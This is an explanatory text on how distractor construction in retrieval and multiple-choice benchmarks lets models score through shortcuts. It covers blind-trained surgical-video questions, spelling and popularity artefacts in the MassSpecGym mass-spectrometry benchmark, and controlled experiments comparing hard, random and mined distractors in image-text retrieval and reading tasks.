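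They compared several ways of writing the wrong answers. In the "style-matched" versions, the language model that wrote them also saw up to 100 correct answers to other questions and had to imitate their length, vocabulary and level of detail. The table shows blind accuracy in percent:

| Source of the wrong answers | 3 wrong answers, as released | 3 wrong answers, trained blind | 6 wrong answers, as released | 6 wrong answers, trained blind |
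|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Original, written with the question | 57.7 | 81.8 | – | – |
| Correct answers to other questions | 55.6 | 69.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama | 48.1 | 88.2 | 38.9 | 86.7 |
| Llama, style-matched | 40.8 | 90.4 | 29.5 | 88.8 |
| MedGemma, style-matched | 44.6 | 83.6 | 32.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen, style-matched | 41.5 | 78.3 | 30.2 | 73.2 |
| Mix of all three, style-matched | 40.1 | 78.9 | 27.7 | 72.5 |

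Without blind training, Llama's style-matched answers looked like one of the best choices for distractors, because the model's accuracy was 40.8 percent with them and 57.7 percent with the original answers. After blind training, they were the easiest of all to reject, with accuracy at 90.4 percent. Style matching had removed the cues that the released model could already use, but Llama's writing still had regularities that the model could learn through training.

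Blind training was least effective against distractors that were correct answers to other questions, since their style doesn't mark them as wrong. The blind model still reached 69.9 percent accuracy, but some of that may come from surgical knowledge. It isn't fully query-blind because it reads the question, which can narrow down the operation or the part of the body. It can then do coarse matching by rejecting answers that belong to a different operation.

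Blind training measures what a model could learn from these answers. A model that trains with the video might learn to use the video instead. Perez and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of model with the video on three versions of their data, adding public surgical data each time, and tested each on their final benchmark of 340 questions:

| Training data | Questions | Accuracy with video | Accuracy without video | Gain from video |
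|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wrong answers | 176,600 | 22.4% | 13.7% | 8.7 points |
| Style-matched mix | 176,600 | 39.5% | 22.7% | 16.8 points |
| Style-matched mix, after removing questions that blind models could answer | 76,000 | 48.2% | 19.1% | 29.1 points |

The model trained on the original wrong answers gained least from the video, which suggests it had learned to choose answers by their wording. Training on the same number of questions with the style-matched mix nearly doubled the gain. The gain rose again after the researchers removed more than half of the questions, so the improvement did not come from more data.

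Part of the improvement may reflect familiarity, because the benchmark's distractors came from the style-matched mix and were unfamiliar to a model trained on the original distractors. Familiarity can't explain the last increase, from 16.8 to 29.1 points, since both models had trained on the mix. But the exact size of that increase is unclear, because with only 340 test questions, each accuracy is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

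## How much did candidate artefacts inflate scores on MassSpecGym?

Two audits in 2026 removed some of the artefacts in the candidate sets of MassSpecGym, the benchmark for identifying molecules from tandem mass spectra, and compared scores before and after. For some systems that read molecules as text, one artefact accounted for nearly the whole score. Other cues remain, and it is harder to tell how much they add.

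The instrument weighs the intact charged molecule as well as its fragments. The intact molecule's mass, called the precursor mass, limits which molecules are possible, and the fragments supply most of the remaining evidence. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) report in *When should we trust the annotation?* that researchers can match only about 10 percent of detected signals to a structure.

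### Two tracks with different chance levels

MassSpecGym contains 231,104 spectra, of which 17,556 form the test set. Bushuiev and colleagues split the data so that every test molecule differs considerably in structure from every training molecule, which keeps a model from answering by recalling a molecule it has seen. Each candidate pool holds up to 256 molecules, mostly from the PubChem database.

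In the mass track, every candidate's mass is within 10 parts per million of the measured mass. In the formula track, every candidate has the same chemical formula as the correct molecule and differs only in how the atoms are joined, as ethanol and dimethyl ether do. Random guessing gets a Recall@1 of 0.40 percent in the mass track and 3.06 percent in the formula track, so a score of 4 percent is ten times chance in the mass track but only about 1.3 times chance in the formula track.

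Models in the mass track are not supposed to know the formula, which would help them a great deal. The June 2026 audit, *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, discarded every mass-track candidate with the wrong formula and picked at random from the rest. This raised recall@1 from 0.43 to 12.98 percent. That is well above chance in the formula track because few mass-matched candidates share the correct formula, whereas the formula track fills its pools with molecules that do. MIST, a trained model that predicts structural features from a spectrum, also scored higher on the mass pools (52.84 percent) than on the formula pools (40.31 percent), with the true formula as an input both times.

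### One molecule, two spellings

A SMILES string describes a molecule's atoms and bonds in a line of text. Most molecules have several valid strings. Toluene, for example, can be written as CC1=CC=CC=C1, which shows the ring's double bonds, or as Cc1ccccc1, where lowercase letters mark the same ring. RDKit, a widely used chemistry program, can convert any valid string to a standard spelling.

In the original benchmark, all the distractors had RDKit's spelling, but the correct molecules kept the spelling of the collections that had supplied their spectra. To exploit this difference, the auditors fine-tuned ChemBERTa, a language model for SMILES strings, to tell correct molecules from distractors sampled from their pools. They then ranked the candidates in each test pool by the model's output. This query-blind classifier had a Recall@1 of 99.66 percent.

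The auditors also tested two systems that do receive the spectrum. One uses an encoder called DreaMS to turn the spectrum into a vector, maps that vector into ChemBERTa's vector space, and ranks the candidates by their similarity to it. The other matches spectra to molecules in a similar way with a model called Chemformer, then writes a SMILES string of its own from the 40 best candidates and reranks them by their similarity to that string. The table shows results on the formula track before and after the auditors gave every string RDKit's spelling:

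| System | Uses the spectrum | Recall@1, original strings | Recall@1, uniform strings | Recall@20, original strings | Recall@20, uniform strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String classifier | No | 99.66% | 8.20% | 99.99% | 38.14% |
| DreaMS + ChemBERTa | Yes | 82.41% | 6.70% | 97.41% | 40.62% |
| Chemformer, two stages | Yes | 63.89% | 7.60% | 75.86% | 39.31% |
| Random ordering | No | 3.06% | 3.06% | 27.74% | 27.74% |

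The correction changed only how the molecules in each pool were written as text. Their atoms, bonds and masses stayed the same, so telling them apart from a spectrum was as hard as before. The accuracy that the systems lost after the correction had therefore depended on how the molecules were written.

Systems that do not take the strings as input could not use this cue. Many models represent a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of structural features computed from its atoms and bonds, and both spellings of toluene give the same fingerprint. The artefact could inflate one system's score by 76 points and leave another's unchanged, so it distorts comparisons more than a cue that helps every system equally.

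The DreaMS system probably picked up the cue indirectly. Its main training loss compared the correct string for each spectrum with the correct strings for other spectra in the batch. All of these had the unstandardised spelling, so recognising it could not lower the loss. But the system also learned to produce vectors close to those of unstandardised strings. At test time, only the correct molecule had such a string, and this loss had never taught the system to score the distractors' spelling. Using other queries' correct items as training distractors had nearly removed retrievers' preference for machine-written text, but it gave no protection here.

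With uniform strings, neither system beat the blind classifier at Recall@1, but both were slightly ahead of it at Recall@20, so the spectrum may have helped them a little. The classifier's 8.20 percent is higher than the scores of three of the four trained baselines that Bushuiev and colleagues published with the benchmark (4.42, 5.09 and 6.56 percent). The fourth, an earlier version of MIST, scored 9.57 percent.

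It is unclear how many published results the spelling affected. The auditors found problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported MassSpecGym results in its first year, but those problems also include leaked test data and software errors.

### Cues that survive uniform spelling

The classifier's remaining 8.20 percent is more than twice the chance level, probably because molecules with published spectra are not a random sample of PubChem. Laboratories can only measure compounds they have, and *Comprehensive Curation and Harmonization of Small-Molecule MS/MS Libraries in Spectraverse* (2026) describes spectral libraries as biased toward well-studied, commercially available compounds. A model can learn to recognise such compounds and rank them higher in any candidate pool.

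To show how strong this cue can be, the auditors ranked the candidates in PubChem's default order. This ranking reached a Recall@1 of 49.98 percent on the formula track, while MIST, the best valid system in the audit's comparison, scored 40.31 percent. They attribute this result to popularity, since common compounds tend to come early in PubChem's order.

The database order is much less useful further down the list. Its Recall@20 is 61.04 percent, compared with 80.46 percent for GLACIER, a model that predicts the spectrum each candidate would produce and compares it with the real one. When the correct molecule isn't first in the database order, it therefore tends to be far down the list.

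A model that receives only structures cannot look up PubChem's order, so 49.98 percent does not estimate how much popularity inflated existing scores. The figure is more relevant to systems that can search a database, and perhaps to language models trained on text about common compounds.

A weaker rule ranks candidates by their number of chiral atoms, whose neighbours can be arranged in two mirror-image ways. Its Recall@1 was 4.88 percent, about level with the weakest trained baselines, and its Recall@20 was 37.86 percent, compared with 27.74 percent by chance. The rule counts only atoms whose arrangement is marked in the SMILES string, and uniform spelling does not add marks that the original record lacked. Part of the cue may therefore come from differences in record-keeping.

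Preferring familiar compounds is sometimes reasonable, as when a chemist analysing a blood sample considers common substances first. But researchers also want these models to identify compounds that no library contains, and preferring molecules similar to those already measured could lead the models to wrong answers in such cases. A benchmark score that benefits from this preference also overstates how well a model interprets spectra.

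Version 1.5 of MassSpecGym, released with the audit, writes all strings in the same format. It does not remove the difference between measured molecules and other PubChem entries, which the audit calls an open design problem.

### Replacing the spectrum in version 1.5

Xue, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5*, measured what was left by testing their own two-stage system on the mass track. The first stage converts the spectrum and each candidate into vectors and compares them, which gave a Recall@1 of 21.01 percent. The second stage reorders the top candidates, mainly by checking whether each could break into pieces with the observed masses, and raised Recall@1 to 31.05 percent.

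Xue and colleagues then reran both stages on the same candidate pools, but replaced the spectrum. One test used the average of all training spectra, and another used a vector of zeros with an empty list of fragments. They also trained a candidate-only baseline, which receives no spectrum and ranks molecules by 24 simple properties and by whether they occur in the training data.

Some molecules in the test set have many spectra and others have only one. The table therefore gives Recall@1 in two ways, with equal weight for each spectrum and with equal weight for each molecule:

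| Input | Recall@1, by spectrum | Recall@1, by molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Real spectrum | 31.05% | 29.05% |
| Average training spectrum | 13.75% | 4.18% |
| Candidate-only baseline | 7.87% | 3.31% |
| Zero spectrum | 2.79% | 1.74% |
| Random ordering | 0.40% | 0.40% |

With the average spectrum, the first stage has the same query vector every time, so its scores depend only on the candidates. The 13.75 percent therefore comes mostly from what the system has learned about which molecules tend to be correct. The candidate-only baseline uses the same kind of cue, but it describes each molecule with 24 properties, while the full system uses 6,311 numbers, so the baseline's lower score is to be expected.

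Xue and colleagues may have added to the cue by leaving the test set's correct molecules out of the training distractors. Training may have lowered the scores of many molecules that reappear as distractors in the test, but it never directly lowered the score of a correct test molecule.

The zero spectrum gives the lowest score, but that score is a poor measure of how strong the candidate cue is. No real spectrum is all zeros, so the system's response to this input may have little to do with its normal behaviour. With zeros, the system scored lower than the candidate-only baseline, although the average spectrum shows that it had learned at least as much about the candidates as the baseline had. Someone who ran only the zero-spectrum test would have concluded that the system hardly used the candidate cue.

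It matters whether accuracy is averaged over spectra or over molecules, because a rule that ignores the spectrum tends to give the same answer for every spectrum of a molecule. If 99 molecules have one spectrum each and another has 101, a rule that is right only for the last molecule scores 50.5 percent by spectrum and 1 percent by molecule. On MassSpecGym, the score with the average spectrum is 44 percent of the score with the real spectra when averaged by spectrum, but only 14 percent when averaged by molecule. A few frequently measured molecules therefore account for much of the accuracy that remains without the real spectrum. The accuracy by molecule is still 4.18 percent, about ten times chance.

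### A spectrum from the wrong molecule

A more realistic replacement is a real spectrum from a different molecule. Xue and colleagues swapped spectra between test molecules with the same precursor mass and the same adduct (the ion attached to the molecule, such as hydrogen or sodium). The system still received a plausible input with the right mass, but the fragments came from a different molecule.

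Only 1,887 spectra, from 301 molecules, had a suitable partner. On these, the system's Recall@1 was 22.79 percent with the real spectra and 13.78 percent with the wrong ones, averaged over three ways of pairing them. The loss was 9.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 13, and 15.3 points by molecule. These losses cannot be subtracted from the 31.05 percent on the full test set, because this subset was harder for the system.

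Xue and colleagues ran the same controls on their first stage alone and on two other retrievers, MSAlign and EmbCos, each as an average of three trained models. All Recall@1 figures in the table weight spectra equally:

| System | Real spectrum | Wrong molecule's spectrum | Average spectrum | Zero spectrum | Loss with wrong spectrum, by molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22.79% | 13.78% | 9.06% | 2.23% | 15.3 points |
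| First stage only | 14.84% | 12.72% | 10.60% | 6.04% | 5.1 points |
| MSAlign | 24.06% | 20.63% | 18.02% | 10.49% | 7.9 points |
| EmbCos | 18.30% | 9.87% | 0.69% | 7.53% | 3.6 points |

MSAlign has the highest score with real spectra, but it keeps most of it when they are replaced with wrong ones. The full system scores slightly lower with real spectra and loses much more when they are replaced, so more of its accuracy depends on the right spectrum. Reordering the candidates by their possible fragments increases that dependence. The first stage alone loses only about two points when measured by spectrum, and the interval for that loss includes zero.

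The controls give very different results for EmbCos, which keeps more than half of its score with a wrong spectrum but almost none with the average one. EmbCos reads a spectrum as a row of mass bins, and averaging thousands of spectra would fill many more bins than any real spectrum does, so the average is probably as unnatural an input for EmbCos as zeros are for the full system. EmbCos's loss with wrong spectra is also uncertain. It is over eight points by spectrum, with an interval that includes zero, but only 3.6 points by molecule, with an interval that excludes zero.

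The wrong-spectrum control also has a weakness, because it leaves some real evidence in place. Two molecules with the same mass can be close isomers, with the same atoms arranged slightly differently. Jürgens and colleagues note that isomers can produce nearly indistinguishable fragments, and Xue and colleagues found that wrong spectra preserved more accuracy when the two molecules were structurally similar. Some of the 13.78 percent may therefore come from matching fragments between the correct molecule and a structurally similar one.

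The wrong spectrum also has the right precursor mass, which helps identify the molecule even when all the candidates have similar masses. When Xue and colleagues ranked candidates only by how closely their masses matched the measured one, they found the correct molecule for 8.11 percent of the full test set. Adding this ranking to the full system's scores raised its Recall@1 from 31.05 to 37.88 percent. Models in the mass track may use the precursor mass, which is part of the query, but this gain does not come from interpreting fragments.

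None of these controls shows how much of the 31.05 percent is inflated. With a real spectrum, the system might use the candidate cue only to choose between molecules that fit the fragments equally well, or it might follow the cue even when the fragments fit another molecule better. The score with the average spectrum would be the same in both cases.

A model can also depend on the spectrum without understanding how molecules break up. Xue and colleagues trained a network to recognise which fragments belong to which peaks, and its similarity scores raised Recall@1 by 0.93 points on validation data. Giving every fragment of a possible mass the same constant score raised it by 1.02 points. The full system had learned to use fragment masses, but the experiment gave no evidence that learned chemistry helped to tell the candidates apart.

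### Distractors that look like measured molecules

The remedy for the remaining cue is to choose distractors that resemble the molecules laboratories measure. Gupta and Skinnider (2026) used a generative model to do this in *Confronting spurious evaluations of computational methods in small molecule mass spectrometry*. They first showed the problem with a simple model that ignores the spectrum and predicts whether a compound is likely to have been measured. Ranking candidates by this prediction alone gave strong results on existing benchmarks.

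*MassSpecGym in the Wild* then sampled new distractors from a generative model that imitates the structures in spectral libraries. It reports that the blind model's performance on MassSpecGym fell from competitive to near random with these distractors. The likelihood ratio for construction artefacts predicts this drop when distractors and correct molecules come from nearly the same distribution.

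The correct molecules stayed the same, so the result is good evidence that the blind model had succeeded because of the difference between measured and unmeasured molecules. Gupta and Skinnider also conclude that nobody can solve the new benchmark without using the spectra, but that is harder to establish, because a different blind model might find regularities in the generated structures. In the surgical-video questions, style-matched wrong answers seemed free of shortcuts until the researchers trained a blind model on them.

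Generated distractors may also preserve the popularity cue or even strengthen it. Many of the generated molecules may never have been made, in which case PubChem would not list them. A system with database access could then choose the candidate that has an entry. Preventing this would require either denying systems database access or using only distractors that are as well documented as the correct molecules.

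Matching distractors to the correct molecules on their properties is also easy to get wrong. Xue and colleagues tried several methods in earlier versions of their work, and none eliminated the accuracy that models achieved without the spectrum.

*MS-AGG* shows how ordinary retrieval tools perform on its machine-generated distractors, which fill the candidate pools for 16,812 of the test spectra. ICEBERG predicts a spectrum for each candidate, FLARE matches peaks to parts of a molecule, and JESTR compares vectors for the spectrum and the molecule.

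| Tool | Recall@1, mass pools | Recall@1, formula pools | Recall@1, generated pools | Recall@20, formula pools | Recall@20, generated pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEBERG | 46.15% | 35.94% | 42.68% | 78.29% | 76.75% |
| FLARE | 24.72% | 22.66% | 20.01% | 75.15% | 66.41% |
| JESTR | 9.14% | 11.85% | 9.59% | 61.46% | 45.78% |

The fairest comparison is between the formula pools and the generated pools, since every candidate in both has the correct formula. FLARE and JESTR lost two to three points at Recall@1, and 9 and 16 points at Recall@20. ICEBERG gained almost seven points at Recall@1 and lost less than two at Recall@20.

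The way the tools work may explain this pattern. FLARE and JESTR learn to score pairs of spectra and molecules directly, so they can also learn which molecules tend to be correct. ICEBERG mainly predicts the spectrum a given molecule would produce, so it is less able to learn such a preference. If this explanation is right, the database distractors inflated the scores of FLARE and JESTR somewhat, especially at Recall@20, but did not account for most of their accuracy.

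Other differences between the pools could produce the same pattern. The generated pools cover fewer spectra and may contain more candidates on average, which would lower the chance level. Their molecules may also be harder or easier to tell apart by their fragments, and ICEBERG's gain suggests that some are easier. Running a spectrum-blind model on both sets of pools would help separate these explanations, because its score would show how much of the candidate cue the generated distractors had removed.

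## How does changing only the distractors expose a shortcut?

Replacing only the distractors in MassSpecGym exposed a blind model's shortcut, and the same kind of experiment works on any retrieval benchmark. The researcher changes where the distractors come from, keeps the query, correct item, model, scoring rule and pool size fixed, and compares the scores.

The pool size has to stay fixed because adding distractors lowers the correct item's chance of ranking first. That chance is (1 − x)^N, where N is the number of distractors and x is the chance that one distractor outscores the correct item. Meivar and Avidan describe x as a property of the model and the distractor source. If N is fixed and the model scores each candidate separately, a change in its benchmark score therefore reflects a change in x.

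### Four strategies on three pools

Suppose a researcher builds three pools of 100 candidates around the same correct item. The mixed pool has nine hard distractors and 90 random ones, the random pool has 99 random distractors, and the hard pool has 99 hard ones. Each hard distractor is a machine-written copy of the correct item with one detail changed. The random distractors are ordinary items from a collection with 1,000 equally common topics. The table shows Recall@1 for four idealised strategies:

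| Strategy | Mixed pool | Random pool | Hard pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the content | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Match the topic | 10% | 95% | 1% |
| Pick the most central candidate | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Reject rewritten candidates | 1.1% | 1% | 100% |

The topic matcher guesses among about ten candidates in the mixed pool and among all 100 in the hard pool. Picking the most central candidate works in the hard pool even if some of the 99 edits change the same detail. For example, if the edits change 11 details nine times each, the correct item differs from the other candidates by an average of 1 detail, while each edit differs from the others by an average of about 1.91. The last strategy eliminates only nine candidates in the mixed pool, but it eliminates every candidate except the answer in the hard pool.

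The most useful clue is whether accuracy rises or falls. Replacing the nine hard distractors with random ones removes the correct item's closest competitors, so a model that matches content should do at least as well as before. A model that relies on cluster cues should do worse, because it can no longer use the hard distractors to locate the answer.

Rejecting rewritten candidates works equally badly in the mixed and random pools, so comparing those two pools would not reveal this shortcut. But its score rises from 1 percent in the random pool to 100 percent in the hard pool. Content matching should not get easier as the distractors become more like the correct item, so a gain like this is also a sign of a shortcut.

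If a model improves when the hard distractors are removed, it could be matching either content or topic. A pool of only hard distractors separates a perfect content matcher from a pure topic matcher, but real models match content imperfectly. Suppose each hard distractor has a 5 percent chance of outranking the correct item, and each random one has a 0.1 percent chance. The model's Recall@1 is then 58 percent in the mixed pool, 91 percent in the random pool and 0.6 percent in the hard pool. By Recall@1 in the hard pool, it looks no better than the topic matcher, but its average rank for the correct item there is about 6, compared with about 50 for the topic matcher. Researchers should therefore look at ranks as well as Recall@1.

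Some shortcuts would pass all three tests. If the correct item carries a mark, like the unusual spelling of molecules in MassSpecGym, a model can use it to tell that item from any distractors that lack the mark. A model that matched the topic and then picked the most central candidate would score at least 95 percent in every pool.

### What the pools must have in common

Changing the source of the distractors can change other things too, so the two sets should match in length, format, position in the list and origin (the same database, website or language model). If a language model wrote the hard distractors and people wrote the random ones, a difference in scores could come from similarity or from writing style. Matching the sets on one property still leaves others free to vary, as Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) acknowledge in *CA-HNM* about two sets of training distractors that they matched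 on retrieval rank.

Distractors that share the correct record's format can lower accuracy more than distractors that share an obvious detail, such as a surname. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, asked models to find one fact among 300 records, padding the records to equal length and balancing the position of the correct one. With unrelated distractors, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were always right. When every distractor followed the correct record's template but described someone else, their accuracy fell to 88.9 and 96.7 percent, respectively. When the distractors were about people who shared the target's surname, the models scored 100 and 98.3 percent.

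Only Claude's 11-point drop was statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 22 points. Even so, a researcher whose hard distractors share the correct item's template should put the random distractors in that template too, because otherwise the format alone could cause a drop in accuracy.

Passage order can change the scores of models that read the whole list. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) tested models that return a probability for each possible answer and write no text. In one version, a model saw a query and up to 100 passages in search-engine order, and chose the most relevant. On a set of scientific claims, shuffling the passages lowered one model's NDCG@10 from 0.525 to 0.180 and another's by 0.130, while a third model's score barely changed. A researcher who left mined distractors in search order but shuffled random ones could mistake the effect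 of order for an effect of the distractors themselves.

Gruber also broke ties by keeping the search engine's order, which can credit a model for the search engine's ranking. Randomising the order and breaking ties at random avoids these problems.

The scoring rule can also change results. Beňová and colleagues kept the same candidates but switched three models from the dot product to cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. The share of image queries for which a correct caption ranked first rose from 5.6–13.4 percent to 10.0–16.4 percent across the three models.

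### Comparing results query by query

Since both pools use the same queries, researchers can compare results query by query. Suppose a model ranks the correct item first for 70 of 100 queries with random distractors and for 60 with hard ones. It may have lost 10 queries and gained none, or lost 30 and gained 20. McNemar's test uses only the queries whose outcome changed. Its exact version gives a p-value of 0.002 in the first case, which is strong evidence of a real difference, and 0.20 in the second, which is weak evidence.

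For reciprocal ranks, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of each change. Dutta and Kanungo (2026) used both tests in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* to compare four image-retrieval systems on the same 1,000 queries. The tests work the same way when the model stays fixed and the distractors change.

### Handcrafted, random and mined distractors

Beňová and colleagues published the most direct version of this experiment for image–text retrieval. They tested CLIP, BLIP-2, FLAVA, SigLIP2 and two models built on Qwen. They took 100 pairs of captions and images from each of two benchmarks, SVO-Probes and SugarCrepe. They used each caption as a query to find images and each image as a query to find captions.

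For every query, they compared distractors from four sources:

- Handcrafted distractors are the benchmark's own.
- Random distractors are ten items drawn from the whole collection.
- Other-mined distractors are wrong items that another model ranked in its top ten, but the tested model did not.
- Self-mined distractors are wrong items from the tested model's own top ten.

Human judges decided which retrieved items were wrong on SVO-Probes, and the language model o3 did so on SugarCrepe. (SugarCrepe's handcrafted distractors are all captions, so they exist only for image queries.) The measure was the share of distractors that scored below the best correct item, which is an estimate of 1 − x. This measure doesn't depend directly on how many distractors a query has. The results for image queries on SVO-Probes were:

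| Model | Random | Handcrafted | Other-mined | Self-mined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.7% | 87.8% | 76.8% | 19.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 85.2% | 41.0% |
| FLAVA | 98.2% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 23.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 99.6% | 94.6% | 87.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 93.0% | 84.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 99.7% | 95.7% | 88.0% | 37.3% |

Caption queries showed the same pattern. For every model and both kinds of query, the other-mined distractors were 6 to 11 points harder than the handcrafted ones, a statistically significant difference.

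Beňová and colleagues also measured how often the correct item beat every distractor in a set. With ten other-mined distractors, it did so for 45 to 60 percent of caption queries and 41 to 74 percent of image queries. Making the task equally hard with random distractors took between 209 and 431 of them, or roughly 20 to 40 for each mined one, depending on the model and the kind of query.

All six models score candidates separately, so they could not use cluster cues in this experiment. Their scores fell as the distractors became more similar to the correct item, which either imperfect content matching or coarse matching would explain. Among the wrong items in the models' top tens, 39 to 53 percent showed the wrong action, while 11 to 30 percent showed the wrong subject. The models may therefore match subjects better than actions, but the collection may also contain more items that nearly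 match and show a different action.

### Why a model's own mistakes are a circular test

Self-mined distractors are the wrong items in a model's own top ten, which guarantees many losses. If the correct item ranks 40th and the top ten are all wrong, all ten distractors outscore it. If it ranks fourth and the other nine are wrong, three of the nine outscore it. Low scores on these distractors therefore do not show that the model understands little, and Beňová and colleagues treat the self-mined result as a lower reference point, not as a test.

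Excluding a model's own top ten creates the opposite problem, because a correct item in the top ten automatically outscores every other-mined distractor. On SVO-Probes, the correct item was outside the top ten for 40 to 72 of the 100 queries. For those queries, it outscored 79 to 91 percent of the handcrafted distractors but only 63 to 74 percent of the other-mined ones. The gap of 6 to 11 points across all queries therefore probably understates how much harder the mined distractors were.

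Choosing distractors with a model that is not being tested avoids both problems. Dutta and Kanungo did this with photographs from Flickr30k, which have human-written captions. They used a separate text model to find the 24 captions most similar to the query, then used their images as distractors. The tested systems ranked all 25 images. Gemini Embedding 2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not differ significantly, while Amazon Nova 2 scored about 13 points lower than Gemini Embedding 2 on Recall@1.

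Choosing distractors with an outside model can still favour some systems. Dutta and Kanungo note that choosing them by caption similarity may help systems that compare vectors, as both Gemini Embedding 2 and Nova 2 do. Two images with similar captions may also look very different. Using several outside models, or checking whether the systems' ranking changes with the choice of model, would reduce this risk.

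### The reversal on SugarCrepe

On SugarCrepe, the handcrafted distractors were harder than the other-mined ones. The table shows the results for image queries, along with a combined score for all the mined distractors, including the model's own:

| Model | Handcrafted | Other-mined | All mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.8% | 97.4% | 90.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 91.2% | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| FLAVA | 96.4% | 99.7% | 93.4% |
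| SigLIP2 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 97.8% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 94.7% | 99.8% | 98.1% |

The difference between handcrafted and other-mined distractors was significant for four of the six models. These percentages are high partly because each image has about five correct captions, and only the best-scoring one has to outscore the distractor. When Beňová and colleagues used only the caption from which SugarCrepe had made the distractor, the correct caption outscored the handcrafted distractors 69 to 80 percent of the time, which was 8 to 16 percentage points lower than against the other-mined ones.

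SugarCrepe's filtering may have made its distractors harder, but excluding the model's own top ten probably also contributed to the reversal. A correct caption was in the top ten for 78 to 95 percent of image queries, and for those queries no other-mined distractor could outscore it. When all mined distractors were included, the handcrafted ones were harder for only two models, SigLIP2 and Qwen3-VL-Embed. That comparison is biased the other way, because it includes distractors chosen for their high scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harder SugarCrepe's distractors are than those in ordinary retrieval.

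Mistakes by o3 are unlikely to have caused the reversal. In a sample that an expert also labelled, o3 missed about a third of the correct matches. Rejecting correct captions would have made the mined distractors look harder, but the other-mined ones looked easier than the handcrafted ones.

### Missing labels and two-way tests

Most queries in SVO-Probes have only one item labelled as correct, but the judges found that 47 to 70 percent of the items in the models' top ten results matched the query. Without those judgements, the mined distractors would have been almost useless because many would have been false negatives.

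The missing labels also make the models look much worse than they are. The top-ranked item was correct for 6 to 21 percent of the 100 queries by the benchmark's labels, but for 54 to 90 percent by the human labels, depending on the model and the kind of query. Missing labels therefore explain most, but not all, of the low scores.

Because annotators can make mistakes, Beňová and colleagues repeated the SVO-Probes comparison for image queries using only items that all three annotators had rejected. The other-mined distractors were still 4 to 8 points harder than the handcrafted ones, though the difference was no longer significant at the 5 percent level for BLIP-2 and FLAVA. The gap grew to between 8 and 19 points for both kinds of query when they used only the three or five items that each model ranked highest.

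The researchers also checked whether success on the handcrafted distractors predicted success in retrieval. A model passed the two-way test for a query if it scored the correct item above all of that query's handcrafted distractors. On SVO-Probes, the models ranked a correct item first for 52 to 91 percent of the queries they passed and for 53 to 86 percent of those they failed. They found no association for any model, but each model failed only 14 to 35 queries, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one.

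Changing the candidates can also produce a misleading improvement. FLAVA has a separate component that classifies an image and a caption as matching or not. It was right for 50 percent of SugarCrepe's pairs, half of which match, and for 83 percent of the pairs that the models had retrieved for caption queries. Its accuracy was higher on the retrieved pairs because it labeled almost every pair "no match" and 83 percent of those pairs did not match. Yes/no tests therefore also need the same share of matching pairs in each version.

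### Separating topic from length in reading tasks

In a reading task, a language model is given the correct document and distractors, and must answer a question. Adding distractors on the question's topic also makes the text longer, so a drop in accuracy could come from their topic or from the extra length. Two studies kept the length roughly fixed and varied how closely the distractors matched the question.

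*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used 270 questions about 85 long documents. The model received the correct document alone or with two or four distractors. The hard distractors were documents on a similar topic that did not contain the answer. The random distractors were hard distractors for other questions, so both kinds came from the same search and filtering process and were 10 to 40 pages long.

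This design is a good way to block construction artefacts. A document that is a hard distractor for one question can be a random distractor for another, so its style or formatting cannot consistently show which kind it is. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No distractors | 2 hard | 2 random | 4 hard | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
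| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

GPT-5 mini scored 3.0 points lower (eight questions) with hard distractors than with random ones when given two documents, and 4.1 points lower (11 questions) when given four. The combined difference was significant (p = 0.016). The pattern was weaker for the other models. Gemini did slightly better with four hard distractors than with four random ones, and Grok did slightly better with two.

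Although the page counts were similar, the typical text was about 11 percent longer with two hard distractors than with two random ones, and about 6 percent longer with four hard ones than with four random ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of topic. But length probably explains little of GPT-5 mini's result. Going from two random distractors to four added about 110,000 characters and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra 28,000 characters with two hard distractors would lower accuracy by about half a point, while the observed gap was three points.

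The researchers chose the correct document's position at random for each combination of question and distractor set, so it could differ between the hard and random versions of the same question. This should not favour either version on average, but it may have added some noise, which using the same position in both would have avoided.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are short phrases in Wikipedia passages. Each question came with 20 excerpts of about 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were the excerpts that BM25 ranked highest for the question. In the far-rank condition, the researchers kept four of those 19 and replaced the other 15 with excerpts from much further down the ranking.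 They excluded any distractor that contained the answer.

The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers that were word for word correct, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. The last column is the gain from replacing the 15 hard distractors, with its 95 percent interval:

| Model and measure | Correct excerpt only | 19 hard | 4 hard, 15 far-rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
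| Phi-2, exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| Phi-2, F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | 0.057 (0.016 to 0.099) |
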